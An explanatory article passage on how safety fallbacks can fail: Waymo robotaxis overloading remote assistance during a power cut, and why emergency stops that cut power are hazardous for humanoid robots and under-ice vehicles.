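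Waymo's cars were programmed to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, but they sometimes also requested confirmation from a remote worker. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had set up these checks early on "out of an abundance of caution", and they had worked in smaller power cuts. In this larger one, the cars sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for an answer, which added to the congestion.

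A queue of this kind grows quickly once requests arrive faster than people can answer them. Suppose 20 workers each take 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 40 a minute. At 10 requests a minute, hardly any car waits. At 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute, and after half an hour a new request has 600 ahead of it and waits 15 minutes. The real queue can't outgrow the fleet, since a waiting car doesn't send new requests, but much of the fleet is blocking the road by the time the queue nears that limit.

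Stopping to request help is a sensible fallback when one car can't proceed on its own. It failed here because a single event left many cars needing help at once, and they shared the same remote staff and streets. Stanford CIS noted that some of the taxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets could require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately.

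Waymo paused the service, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It then began giving the whole fleet information about regional power cuts, so that the cars could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for first responders.

Waymo reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The figure suggests that the basic driving rule usually worked, but Waymo doesn't say how many cars got stuck or for how long. It also doesn't estimate how fewer checks will affect the risk of collisions. The checks presumably caught some mistakes, so the company has relaxed one constraint to reduce a different harm. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Insurance Journal that regulators should now require some proof that the cars could handle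 an earthquake. An earthquake could also damage the phone network the cars use to request help.

### When the fallback is the hazard

The stop button on most machines cuts the power. An industrial arm bolted to the floor can lock its brakes and stay where it is. A humanoid robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so without power it falls. If a rigid pole 1.7 metres tall tips over from rest, its top hits the ground at about 7 metres a second. A limp robot would fold at the knees and land more slowly, but 50 kilograms of metal could still seriously injure someone beside it.

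Many underwater vehicles drop a weight in an emergency and float to the surface, where they can send their position by satellite. Under an ice shelf, the same action pins the vehicle against the ice, where no satellite signal can reach it.

Safety standards for machinery distinguish three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. In a category 1 stop, the controller brings the machine to rest and then removes power. A category 2 stop leaves the power on. The international standard for emergency stops, ISO 13850, permits only categories 0 and 1. A humanoid could comply by kneeling or sitting down before the power goes off. But that takes time and needs working motors, sensors and balance software, and a fault in one of them may be the reason for the stop.

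In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. Unless such a robot can lie down safely whatever fault occurs, its owner has to keep people out of the area where it could fall. That makes a humanoid much less useful in a workplace built for people.
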